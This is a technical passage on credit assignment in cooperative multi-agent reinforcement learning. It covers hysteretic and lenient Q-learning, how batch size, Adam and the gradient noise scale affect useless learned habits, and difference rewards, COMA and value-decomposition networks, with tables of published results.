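| 1 (zero-sum) | 0 | 50% | Never tried |

Superstition is therefore not needed to explain the zero-sum teams' caution. With a multiplier of 1, equal teams also earn no more from an average match than from one in which nobody scores. This does not make inaction the best policy, because a team can still earn 2 by scoring against passive opponents, but untrained players may rarely score.

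Removing the penalties also carried a risk, because a team that loses nothing when its opponents score has less reason to stop them. The developers mention that self-play helped prevent the two teams from collaborating. They also used the multiplier to produce opponents of different difficulty.

### Learning less from bad news

In the climbing game, most of the bad results from playing A come from the partner's exploration. An agent could therefore give low rewards less weight. The extreme version remembers only the best reward that each action has ever earned, which is 11 for A. Hysteretic Q-learning lies between this and ordinary Q-learning, as *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. Matignon and colleagues introduced the method in 2007. In a game with a single move, it updates the estimated value Q of an action after a reward r by

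$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\begin{cases}\alpha\,\big(r-Q(a)\big) & \text{if } r\ge Q(a)\\[2pt] \beta\,\big(r-Q(a)\big) & \text{if } r<Q(a)\end{cases}$$

The step size β for disappointing rewards is smaller than the step size α for good ones. The next table shows where agent 1's estimates settle when both step sizes are small and its partner plays at random.

| Weight on bad news | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
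| β = α (ordinary Q-learning) | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| β = α/10 | 6.67 | 4.76 | 4.17 |
| β = 0 | 11 | 7 | 5 |

With β at a tenth of α, A already has the highest value for both agents. They therefore start to play A more often, which raises its value further.

Lenient learning changes the weight over time. Its inventors designed it for evolutionary algorithms, and other researchers later adapted it for learning agents. In Wei and Luke's version, every action has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent takes the action. The agent always learns from a reward that is at least as high as its current estimate. It learns from a lower one only with probability

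$$1-e^{-1/(\theta\,T(a))}$$

where θ sets how lenient the agent is. With θ = 1, the agent at first learns from only 2% of disappointing rewards. After it has taken the action about 640 times, the temperature is down to 2 and the share is 39%. By then its teammates should have become more competent, so a low reward says more about the action itself.

Wei and Luke compared the methods on three versions of the climbing game, tuning each method's settings and then running it 10,000 times on each version. In the second version, when both agents play B, they earn either 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7. In the third, every payoff is random, with the same averages as before. The table shows the share of runs in which the agents found the best joint action.

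| Payoffs | Ordinary | Best reward only | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 17% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Random when both play B | 18% | 28% | 75% | 99% |
| All random | 18% | 39% | 26% | 90% |

Matignon and colleagues got similar results for the first two versions, where hysteretic learning succeeded in 100% and 82% of 500 runs. It never succeeded in the third version, so the result there depends heavily on the settings.

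The second and third rows show how an agent can overvalue B by giving low rewards little or no weight. An agent that remembers only the highest reward from each action assigns B a value of 14, more than the 11 it can get from A. A hysteretic agent overvalues B by less. If both agents keep playing B, the hysteretic agent's estimate of B settles at 14α/(α + β), which is about 12.7 when β is a tenth of α.

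No fixed α and β avoid both problems in this example. For A to look best to both agents while they explore, β has to be less than a seventh of α. For the agents to value B below 11 once they both play it, β has to be more than 3/11 of α. Hysteretic agents can still succeed if they settle on A before playing B together very often.

Lenience avoids this conflict by fading, but it has to fade at the right time. Wei and Luke's best settings for θ were 10 million with fixed payoffs, 1,000 with one random payoff and 10 when all were random, so the designer needs some idea of how random the payoffs are. If the starting estimates are too high, every reward falls below them and a lenient agent ignores nearly all of them. In the climbing game, success dropped quickly once the starting estimates rose above 10.

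Larger teams make random rewards harder to handle. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to more players and made the payoff for the worse outcome random. Hysteretic learning found the best result in at least 98% of runs with two or three agents, but in only 14% with four and 56% with five. Ordinary Q-learning fell to 6% with four agents and 10% with five.

Hysteretic and lenient agents are also less reliable in games that take many steps. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) turns the climbing game into a task in which two firefighters each make an irreversible choice on the way to a fire. Hysteretic and lenient agents usually did well when they could see each other choose, but settled on worse combinations when they could not. The paper's own method discards whole episodes whose total reward falls outside the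 range the agent has learned to expect from successful coordination, and it consistently found the best combination in both layouts.

Zhang and colleagues tested a newer form of optimism, which averages exponentials of the rewards so that high ones count for more. On the ring of four positions, it moved the agents from the safe outcome to the best one. On a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, the gains were small. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2 (standard deviation 1.6), hysteretic learning 167.9 (2.0) and ordinary Q-learning 167.1 (4.1). The derivation of the learning rule assumes that actions have fixed outcomes, so these results are little evidence of how much the optimism hurts when outcomes are random.

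Some penalties result from an agent's own bad action, and an optimistic agent discounts those too. Matignon and colleagues had two predators chase a prey around a grid, with a reward of 10 for a capture and a penalty of 50 for colliding or attacking without support. Hysteretic agents made about 40 captures per trial, agents that remembered only the best reward made about 25, and ordinary agents made the fewest. But ordinary agents also received the fewest penalties in the last 1,000 trials, with 2,325, compared with 3,333 for hysteretic agents and 6,109 for agents that remembered only the best reward.

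In *Roller Champions*, discounting penalties in this way could help players keep attacking while their teammates were still learning. But it would also weaken what they learned from conceding a goal, and the players trained without penalties took longer to learn to defend.

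## What larger batches do and do not fix

Ubisoft's developers said they increased the batch size to prevent superstition in *Roller Champions*. Much of the false credit for a useless jump comes from luck, which averages out over more matches. But a larger batch also means fewer updates from the same amount of play, which cancels more of the benefit than one might expect.

### Averaging over more matches

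In the jump example, the agent makes one choice per match, so the batch size here counts matches. With one teammate, each match pushes an action's score up or down by 0.25, while the slightly useful action gains only 0.005 on average. Averaging B independent matches keeps the 0.005 and shrinks the noise to 0.25/√B. With n teammates the noise is √n times as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{0.005}{0.25\sqrt{n/B}} = 0.02\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}$$

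| Matches per batch | Typical noise, one teammate | Ratio, one teammate | Ratio, 25 teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 1,024 | 0.0078 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 250,000 | 0.0005 | 10 | 2 |

With one teammate and 16 matches, the update raises the probability of the useful action about 53% of the time, little better than chance. The figure rises to 74% with 1,024 matches and 98% with 10,000.

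The useless jump still gains probability in about half of all batches, however large they are, but larger batches make the gain smaller. The typical push on the jump is more than twelve times the useful action's average push in a batch of 16, and half that average in a batch of 10,000.

### Why time steps count for less

Game developers usually count a batch in time steps, but a hundred time steps from one match provide less information than a hundred matches. Suppose a batch contains 100 matches of 100 steps each, and drawing defenders away for a whole match raises the chance of a goal by 0.02. If the agent picks a behaviour at kick-off and sticks to it, the batch contains only 100 real choices. At every later step the agent is almost certain to continue, and the update hardly changes the probability of an action that is already almost certain. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.02 × √100 =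 0.2, compared with 2 for 10,000 separate matches.

An agent that makes a new choice at every step does even worse. If the choices have equal effects that add up, each one changes the chance of a goal by only 0.0002. The useful pushes in a match still add up to 0.005, but the noise from 100 random choices adds up to 2.5, and the ratio of useful push to noise for the whole batch falls to 0.02.

Neighbouring steps also show the agent nearly the same situation, so their pushes may be correlated. If B samples come in groups of k, and any two pushes in a group have correlation ρ, the batch reduces noise only as much as

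$$\frac{B}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent samples would. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 time steps are worth about 920.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a battle game with five players on each side. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they report that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Collecting twice as much data as the training program used brought a small improvement. They suggest the improvement was small partly because using two adjacent samples from one game may be almost as bad as using the same sample twice.

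### The same data in fewer updates

So far the larger batch has come with more matches. Now suppose the developers can afford N matches in total. A batch of B gives them N/B updates, each with step size η. As long as the policy has not moved far, the useful action's score rises by

$$\frac{N}{B}\cdot\eta\cdot 0.005$$

on average, while the chance drift in the useless action's score is typically

$$\eta\cdot\frac{0.25}{\sqrt B}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{N}{B}}=\frac{0.25\,\eta\sqrt N}{B}$$

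Dividing the first by the second gives 0.02√N, which does not depend on the batch size or the step size. One update from 10,000 matches therefore separates the useful action from the useless one exactly as well as 1,000 updates from ten matches each.

The table shows this for 10,000 matches and a step size of 0.1. The last column gives the step size that would bring both scores back to the values in the top row.

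| Matches per batch | Updates | Rise in the useful action's score | Typical drift in the useless action's score | Step size that restores the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 100 |

In the top row, the probability of the useless jump typically ends up at about 62% or 38% instead of 50%. In the third row, it moves by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the probability of the useful action hardly moves either, so the small change doesn't show that superstition has been cured.

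The random walk described earlier has the same tradeoff. Batches of ten increase the average time to drift above 90% or below 10% from about 2,400 matches to about 240,000, but raising the step size from 0.1 to 1 brings it back to about 2,400.

A larger batch can therefore reduce superstition only if something else changes with it, most obviously the amount of data. If the developers keep 1,000 updates and raise the batch from 10 to 100, the useful action's score still rises by 0.5, while the typical drift falls from 0.25 to 0.08. This improvement requires ten times as many matches.

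Changing the policy less in total can also help if the actions worth learning have large effects. Suppose shooting raises the chance of a goal by 0.5, and training uses 10,000 matches and a step size of 0.1. The probability of shooting climbs from 50% to about 99% with batches of 10 and to about 87% with batches of 100. The probability of the useless jump typically drifts by 12 percentage points with batches of 10 and by one point with batches of 100. Once the agent has nearly mastered shooting, further changes mostly add drift. However, the developers could get the same result by keeping batches of 10 and cutting the step size to 0.01.

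The remaining possible benefit of larger batches is that they keep the agent from committing too early. The formulas above assume that every match changes the scores as much as the first one did, but corrections become much weaker once a policy has drifted far. An agent that averages many matches before each update is less likely to drift that far by luck, so it can still learn from later matches. But if the step size grows in proportion to the batch, most of this protection also disappears, and large steps can themselves get an agent stuck, as in the tests by Chung and colleagues.

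*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found this pattern in simulations of a different kind of lock-in, where a policy that reinforces its own answers collapses once the problem passes a threshold size. With a fixed step size, increasing the batch size 16-fold, from 8 to 128, raised the threshold only 2.2-fold, from 355 to 765. When the step size grew in proportion to the batch size, the threshold stayed between 521 and 572. At a batch size of 512, the proportional step was too large, and every run collapsed.

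### Adam and rescaled advantages

Most large training programs use Adam instead of the plain update. Adam divides each update to a parameter by a running estimate of that parameter's recent gradient size. For a useless action, the gradient is only noise. A batch 100 times larger makes this noise ten times smaller, but Adam then divides by a number that is also ten times smaller, so a typical step stays about the same size.

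With a fixed amount of data, larger batches still shrink the drift because there are fewer steps. But the drift shrinks in proportion to 1/√B instead of 1/B, so a batch 100 times larger cuts it to a tenth. The useful action's rise also falls to a tenth, and the ratio between the two is again 0.02√N. To undo both reductions, the developers would need to raise the step size only in proportion to √B. This square-root rule is approximate because Adam's running estimate adapts slowly.

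Many programs, including MAPPO, also rescale the advantages in each batch by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. In the jump example, the standard deviation is 0.5 with one teammate and 2.5 with 25 teammates.

| Teammates | Useful action's average push after rescaling | Typical noise in one sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

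Rescaling keeps the drift of a useless action from growing with the team, but it also shrinks the push on the useful action. The ratio between the two stays the same, and so does the number of matches the agent needs. Batch size has only a small effect on the expected update. Each match is part of the average that the program subtracts, which multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/B, where B is the number of matches in the batch. This is a loss of about 6% with 16 matches and 0.1% with 1,000.

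### The gradient noise scale

How large a batch is worth collecting depends on how noisy the gradient is compared with its average. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this comparison into a single number, the gradient noise scale. If G is the true gradient and Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single samples, the simple version is

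$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components, and the denominator is the squared length of the true gradient. In the jump example, the ratio for the useful action alone is about 0.0625/0.000025 = 2,500 matches with one teammate and 62,500 matches with 25 teammates. At that batch size, the signal and the noise are equal.

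The number is useful because it predicts when larger batches stop paying. A step along the estimated gradient improves the policy in proportion to its length, but curvature and noise impose a cost that grows with the square of the length. Choosing the best length for each batch gives an improvement per update of

$$\Delta(B)=\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{1+\mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

where the exact noise scale in this formula also weights each direction by its curvature. Far below the noise scale, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update. Far above it, doubling the batch achieves almost nothing.

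For a whole training run, McCandlish and colleagues derived a trade-off between the number of updates S and the number of samples E needed to reach a given level of skill:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. The table follows from the formula.

| Batch size | Updates, relative to the minimum | Samples, relative to the minimum |
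|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11 | 1.1 |
| The critical size | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times the critical size | 1.1 | 11 |

Small batches thus use data most efficiently. This is consistent with the analysis of the jump, where splitting the same matches into fewer, larger batches did not improve accuracy. Larger batches save time because many machines can collect the matches in parallel.

A program can estimate the noise scale with little computation by comparing the average squared length of the gradient at two batch sizes, since noise adds tr(Σ)/B to that average at batch size B. But the estimate depends on the step size. When McCandlish and colleagues lowered the ratio of step size to batch size sixteenfold in the middle of training, the measured noise scale rose sixteenfold and later returned to about its old value. They explain that a policy training with larger steps stays further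 from its optimum, and that the true gradient is longer at that distance.

They tested the theory on image recognition, text and games, tuning the step size separately for each batch. The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks where these quantities differed by six orders of magnitude. For games, they counted individual observations:

| Game | Noise scale at the start | Noise scale, average | Critical batch at the start | Critical batch, average |
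|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Atari games | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota, five against five | 100,000 | 24,000,000 | Not measured | Over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

In their discussion, McCandlish and colleagues put the noise scale for the five-player game at 10 million or more, well above that of the one-player game. They suspect the difference comes from the greater diversity of situations, since the five-player game uses the whole map and allows vastly more combinations of heroes. They also expect credit assignment to add noise in complex games generally, but they do not single out shared rewards.

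The measurements cannot separate these explanations, because team size and diversity changed together. The two versions of Dota started at the same noise scale and diverged later. Berner and colleagues offer some evidence that sharing rewards matters too. They report that giving each hero less of its teammates' rewards reduced the gradient's variance early in training.

The noise scale is also limited because it describes the whole network, and McCandlish and colleagues warn that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales. This matters especially for superstition, because the true gradient for a useless action is zero, which makes its own noise scale infinite. A batch large enough for the network as a whole to learn quickly may still produce a gradient estimate for the jump that is pure noise.

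### Batch experiments in team games

*Roller Champions* used PPO, and the closest published tests of its remedy come from MAPPO, the multi-agent version. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* varied the batch size, the amount of experience used in each round of updates, in StarCraft battles and football scenarios. In nearly every case, teams trained with batches below a critical size ended up playing poorly. Above that size, larger batches did not necessarily improve the final result, and a team could need more play to reach a given level, such as winning 80% of its StarCraft battles.

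A second test in the same paper split each round of experience into one, two or four portions, called mini-batches. Using the whole round at once gave the best result on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps. With four portions, the agents failed on all of the selected maps.

Splitting a batch does not change the amount of data, so here the larger batch performed better without additional matches. Cleaner credit may not be the reason. Splitting the data into four portions means taking four times as many steps per pass, and with Adam at a fixed step size, this doubles the drift of a useless action. The later portions also update a policy that has already moved away from the one that collected the data. The paper reports a related result, that going over the data too many times hurt performance, and its explanation is that the agents' policies change too much between rounds and destabilise one another's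 learning. Smaller steps might have prevented the poor performance with four portions.

OpenAI Five trained on far larger batches, of up to about three million time steps. To see whether this was worthwhile, Berner and colleagues ran smaller experiments covering roughly the first week of training. They added machines along with the batch, so the larger batches contained new games, not repeated ones. Going from 123,000 to 983,000 time steps sped up learning by a factor of about 2.5, measured at a skill rating of 175. (A random player rates 0, and the version that beat the world champions rated 254.)

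The speedup is measured in parameter updates. The larger batch used eight times as much data per update and needed 2.5 times fewer updates, so it took about 3.2 times as much data to reach the same skill. If the trade-off formula applies, these figures imply a critical batch size of about 270,000 time steps at that stage. This estimate is rough because the researchers ran most settings only once and did not retune the step size for each batch, which they say they lacked the resources to do. The benefit of the larger batch seemed to grow with skill, as the formula would predict if the noise scale rises during training.

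In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, one to three hiders compete against one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Every hider receives 1 if no hider is visible to a seeker and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) measured how long training took to reach the stage at which hiders lock away the ramps that seekers could use to climb into the hiders' shelter.

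With the standard batch of 64,000 chunks of ten time steps each, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours. With 32,000 chunks, training took longer but needed about the same amount of play. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, training never converged.

The result at 32,000 fits the theory well, since a batch somewhat below the critical size should slow training without requiring more data. The failures at 16,000 and 8,000 do not fit, because the trade-off formula implies that small batches learn slowly but use data efficiently, and should eventually succeed. The steps may have been too large for such noisy gradients, which would make these failures a case of early commitment. Baker and colleagues do not test this, and a smaller step size might have changed the outcome.

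All three studies measured skill or how quickly it was acquired, and none counted useless habits. Skill is a poor substitute for that count, since the agent in Invest scored respectably while running to its corner. Developers could easily run a direct test by adding a button that does nothing, training several teams at each batch size on the same total amount of play, and recording how often each player ends up pressing the button. If larger batches reduce superstition, players trained with them should drift less toward or away from the button. The comparison would have to include retuned step sizes to show whether batch size caused the difference.

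### Comparisons at equal data

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that after the same number of updates, a run with a larger batch has trained on more data and may do better for that reason alone. They trained a language model on mathematics problems and compared batch sizes at the same total number of answers. Each update used eight answers to each of P problems, and they used each batch for only one update.

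They raised the step size in proportion to √P, following the arithmetic for Adam. The learning curves for 64 to 1,024 problems per batch then nearly coincided. This sixteenfold difference in batch size changed how many updates the model needed, but hardly changed how much it learned from a given number of answers. The curves for 2,048 and 4,096 problems diverged from the others. The average length of the gradient followed a similar pattern. It fell almost in proportion to 1/√P up to 1,024 problems, as expected when a gradient is mostly noise, and more slowly at the largest sizes.

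When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems without changing the step size, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same accuracy. This real training run shows the same effect as the table for the jump. The larger batch reduced the model's total movement, which also slowed the learning that was intended.

In a single-agent study, larger batches helped only up to a point. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) trained PPO agents to find a hidden platform in a simulated pool, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Each agent trained for three million time steps, using 100 parallel copies of the pool to make the samples less correlated. Agents with batches of 800 or 1,600 steps generally failed to find the best policy. Those with batches of 3,200 or more reached similar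 final results, but agents with 3,200 learned faster than agents with 12,800.

Here a larger batch helped even though the data were fixed. Liu and Borisyuk suggest a reason that the jump example leaves out. When rewards are rare, a small batch may contain none, so the agent has nothing useful to learn from. A bad update produces a worse policy, which finds even fewer rewards, making later updates worse still. They did not isolate this cause, but it is the kind of early commitment that a larger batch could prevent.

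The evidence on larger batches with equal data is therefore mixed, which is consistent with the arithmetic. Batch size hardly matters over a wide range when a model starts with a reasonable policy and frequent rewards, as in the mathematics problems. It matters more when an untrained model can spoil the data it will learn from. Teams that start from random play, like those in *Roller Champions*, are closer to the second case.

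*Two Clocks* (2026), which also studies language models, compares how many samples training needs to reach the same target with one batch size and with another eight times as large. It derives a critical batch size that falls as the step size grows. It finds that, under the square-root rule, the noise scale alone does not determine this size. A batch size that worked in one project is therefore a weak guide for another with different settings.

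When to use large batches during training is also disputed. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) proposes starting small and enlarging the batch as the policy's behaviour settles, on the hypothesis that precise gradients help mainly once the policy has stopped changing quickly. The rise in the noise scale during training supports this schedule. But chance habits can form in the first few thousand matches, and small early batches allow them to unless the step size is small too. The schedule is meant to speed up learning, and a developer worried about superstition might instead start with large batches and shrink them later.

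### Errors that survive a larger batch

Averaging removes only errors that vary randomly from match to match. The mistaken critic described earlier, used as a baseline, gave the useless jump an average push of −0.05. In a single match, the noise of 0.25 hides this push. In a batch of 10,000 matches, the noise falls to about 0.0025, one-twentieth the size of the push, so the agent reliably learns the wrong lesson.

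*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) measured this trade-off in simulated control tasks. It compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which instead scores each attempt against the average of a group. It used a reference gradient from about two million attempts as the true gradient. In a task with a running robot, the critic made PPO's gradient less noisy but also shifted its average away from the true direction, especially when training relied heavily on the critic's predictions in place of actual rewards. With small batches, the lower noise mattered more than the error. As the batches grew, GRPO caught up with PPO, though it needed larger batches in longer tasks, where its noise scale was higher.

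This suggests that a team's critic and batch size should be chosen together. A critic can greatly reduce the number of matches needed when teammates add noise, but a larger batch will not correct the critic's errors.

In methods that learn from stored matches, a larger batch may contain no new experience. In the earlier replay buffer example, drawing more stored matches would only reinforce the agent's estimate that jumping hurts the team.

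The noise scale is a poor guide for such methods. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied single agents that estimate the value of each action from a replay buffer, on 12 simulated control tasks. They found that the critical batch size estimated from the noise scale correlated little with the batch size that worked best. The best size depended instead on the number of updates per new time step of experience. For swinging up a pole on a cart, their fitted rule gives a batch of 1,040 at one update per four time steps, but only 208 at eight updates per time step. They reason that combining a large batch with many updates trains the network too often on the same stored data, so that it fits the buffer well but new situations badly.

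Larger batches may help with false cues that come from the agent's own habits, but only if the agent sometimes departs from those habits. In Suau's corridor, the agent that was 90% optimal reached the door without the key, where its location misleads it, only about once in 1,000 visits. A batch with 100 visits has only about a 10% chance of including one such visit, while a batch with 10,000 should include about ten. This may be why larger batches helped some of his agents. But if the agent never arrives without the key under its current policy, no batch collected with that policy will contain the counterexample, and someone has to put the agent at the door without the key.

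## Estimating each agent's own contribution

A larger batch averages out the noise that teammates add to an agent's credit. Another approach is to estimate what each agent contributed and use only that estimate to update the agent. If the estimate is exact, a useless jump gets no credit in any match, so there is no noise to average out.

### Comparing with a default action

The simplest estimate is a difference reward. The training program subtracts the reward the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action and its teammates had done the same as before:

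$$D_i = r(s,\mathbf{u}) - r\big(s,(\mathbf{u}_{-i},c_i)\big)$$

Here, s is the situation, **u** is the whole team's actions, **u**₋ᵢ is the teammates' actions, and cᵢ is agent i's default action, such as standing still. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant that compares the reward with what the team would have received without the agent.

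In the jump example, suppose the agent jumps and its teammate scores. The program replays the match with the agent standing still, and the teammate scores again, so the jump earns 1 − 1 = 0. In a match without a goal, it earns 0 − 0 = 0. The result is the same however many teammates there are. This method applies the replacement test for superstition to every action during training.

A useful action still gets credit. Suppose drawing a defender away turns a miss into a goal in 2% of matches and never does the reverse. Its difference reward is 1 in those matches and 0 in the rest. With a baseline of 0.01, the average push on the action is 0.005, as before, but the typical noise is about 0.05. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.1, compared with 0.02 for the shared reward with one teammate and 0.002 with 100 teammates. Because averaging reduces noise by the square root of the number of matches,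 an agent with 100 teammates needs about 2,500 times fewer matches with the difference reward than with the shared reward.

Difference rewards encourage agents to help the team rather than act selfishly. The term subtracted from the team's reward does not depend on the agent's action, so any change in that action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. Tumer and Wolpert call such a system "factored" in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*.

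They tested the idea on a selection problem. Each of 100 agents decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group, aiming to make the devices' errors cancel out. Agents that learned from the team's result had difficulty learning, and a simple search that kept any improvement did better. The best agents compared the team's result with its average over their own possible actions instead of with a fixed default. Their lead over the search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices.

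The method's main drawback is the replay. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that the method typically requires a simulator and a separate simulation for each agent. The replay must also repeat the same chance events. If it redraws them in the jump example, the difference is 1 in a quarter of matches, −1 in another quarter and 0 in the rest, so its variance is twice that of the original reward. A learned model of the reward can replace the simulator, but the model will make errors. Someone also still has to choose the default action, even in a game like *Roller Champions* that has no "do nothing" action.

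Designers sometimes know without running a simulation that a choice had no effect. In Dota 2, an action can include details such as a target or a position, and the game ignores any that do not apply. Berner and colleagues left the ignored details out of OpenAI Five's updates because the gradients from them "would be pure noise".

### Comparing with the agent's usual behaviour

Foerster and colleagues replaced the simulator with a critic. Their method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), trains a critic Q to predict the team's future reward from the situation and every agent's action. It then compares the prediction for what the agent did with the average prediction for everything the agent might have done:

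$$A_i(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a'\mid\tau_i)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}_{-i},a')\big)$$

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ and weights each by how likely the agent's policy is to choose it given τᵢ, what the agent has seen and done so far. The teammates' actions stay fixed in both terms. The comparison comes from the agent's own policy, so no one has to choose a default action.

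Suppose the teammate shoots left or right with equal probability, and only shots to the left score. After a shot to the left, an exact critic predicts a return of 1 whether the agent jumped or stood still. COMA's counterfactual baseline is therefore also 1, and the jump gets zero credit. After a shot to the right, the prediction and the baseline are both 0, so the jump again gets zero credit. A baseline of 0.5, which ignores the teammate's choice, would give the jump a credit of 0.5 after a shot to the left and −0.5 after a shot to the right.

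A critic with one output for every combination of actions would be impractically large. For three *Roller Champions* players with 99 actions each, it would need 970,299 outputs. COMA instead feeds the teammates' actions into the network, which then outputs one value for each of the remaining agent's 99 actions. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a network to predict the baseline directly. The network's inputs are every agent's observations and the teammates' actions, but not the action of the agent being evaluated.

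Kuba and colleagues, whose theorem says how much variance teammates can add, prove a matching result for COMA. With exact critics, the extra variance over the decentralised estimate is at most

$$\frac{(\epsilon_i B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This bound depends only on agent i's largest local advantage εᵢ and the largest gradient Bᵢ of its log-probability, and has no term for team size. The remaining noise comes from the agent's own random choices.

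Kuba and colleagues then derive the baseline that makes this remaining noise as small as possible. It averages the critic's predictions too, but also weights each action by the squared length of its gradient:

$$b^*(s,\mathbf{u}_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_i}\big[Q(s,\mathbf{u}_{-i},a)\,\|\nabla\log\pi_i(a\mid s)\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_i}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi_i(a\mid s)\|^2\big]}$$

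Rare actions have large gradients, so an error in their credit changes the policy a lot. The optimal baseline therefore stays close to the values of those actions. To save computation, Kuba and colleagues use the gradient at the policy network's output instead of the gradient for the whole network.

Suppose an agent has two actions and takes the useful one 90% of the time, and that action adds 0.02 to the team's reward. The table shows the push on that action's score, assuming an exact critic.

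| Baseline | After the useful action (90% of matches) | After the other action (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.0002 | 0.0162 | 0.0018 |
| Optimal | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

Both baselines give the same average update, but with COMA's baseline, most of the learning signal comes from the rare matches in which the agent doesn't take its usual action. The optimal baseline spreads the signal evenly across matches. In an example by Kuba and colleagues, an agent has three actions, worth 2, 1 and 100, and takes the first 80% of the time. The optimal baseline reduces the variance of the update from 1,015 to 673.

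The two baselines are equally good for a useless jump, since both give it zero credit. Neither would undo an existing habit of jumping, because zero credit leaves the policy unchanged. An entropy bonus could undo the habit more easily here than under a shared reward, because the noise that made its pull toward 50% tiny by comparison would be gone.

Kuba and colleagues tested the optimal baseline in StarCraft battles and in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls part of a simulated robot and all agents share a reward. COMA earned higher rewards with it on three easy StarCraft maps. Adding it to multi-agent PPO reduced the standard deviation of the gradient's length by 67% on a map with three agents, but by only 3% to 9% on the four robots. Performance improved on most robots, with the largest gain on the one with six agents, and the win rate on one StarCraft map rose from zero to 90%.

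That last gain probably overstates the benefit of the optimal baseline. Because the baseline needs a critic that takes actions as input, Kuba and colleagues ran both versions of PPO without generalized advantage estimation, the usual way of blending actual rewards with a critic's predictions. With that method, MAPPO won at least 88% of battles on each of the four hard maps they used, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*.

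### Splitting the team's value

Value decomposition works with agents that learn the value of each action directly. Sunehag and colleagues designed value-decomposition networks (VDN) partly to deal with "spurious reward signals" from teammates' unseen behaviour. Each agent has a network that values its actions from its own observations, and the training program assumes that these values add up to the team's value:

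$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{u}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde Q_i(h_i,u_i)$$

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far. The program has no data on how much each agent contributed to the team's reward. It compares only the sum with that reward and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. After training, each agent picks the action that has the highest value according to its own network.

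Suppose again that only a teammate's shots to the left score. If the agent jumps in half of all matches whatever its teammate does, the sum fits the rewards best when the teammate's network values left at 1 and right at 0, and the agent's network values jumping and standing still equally, so the jump gets no credit. But if the agent happened to jump before every shot to the left and stand still before every shot to the right, giving the jump all the credit would fit the rewards equally well. The program can tell which action earned the reward only if the agents' choices vary independently.

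Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-player tasks, including versions of Fetch, Switch and Checkers. In Switch, the players had to pass each other to reach opposite ends of a map, with or without narrow corridors. In Checkers, one player earned the team 10 points for each apple and the other only 1, so the second player had to clear the lemons and leave the apples. They ran each design ten times for 50,000 episodes. Designs with a separate value for each agent did much better on average than independent agents trained on the team's reward or a single network choosing both players' actions. Lazy agents still appeared in one version of Fetch, however.

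The learned values in a game of Fetch give more direct evidence about credit than the scores do. Both players received the same reward for every pick-up and delivery. Yet each player's learned value generally rose before its own deliveries and not before its teammate's, so the networks had mostly learned which player earned each reward.

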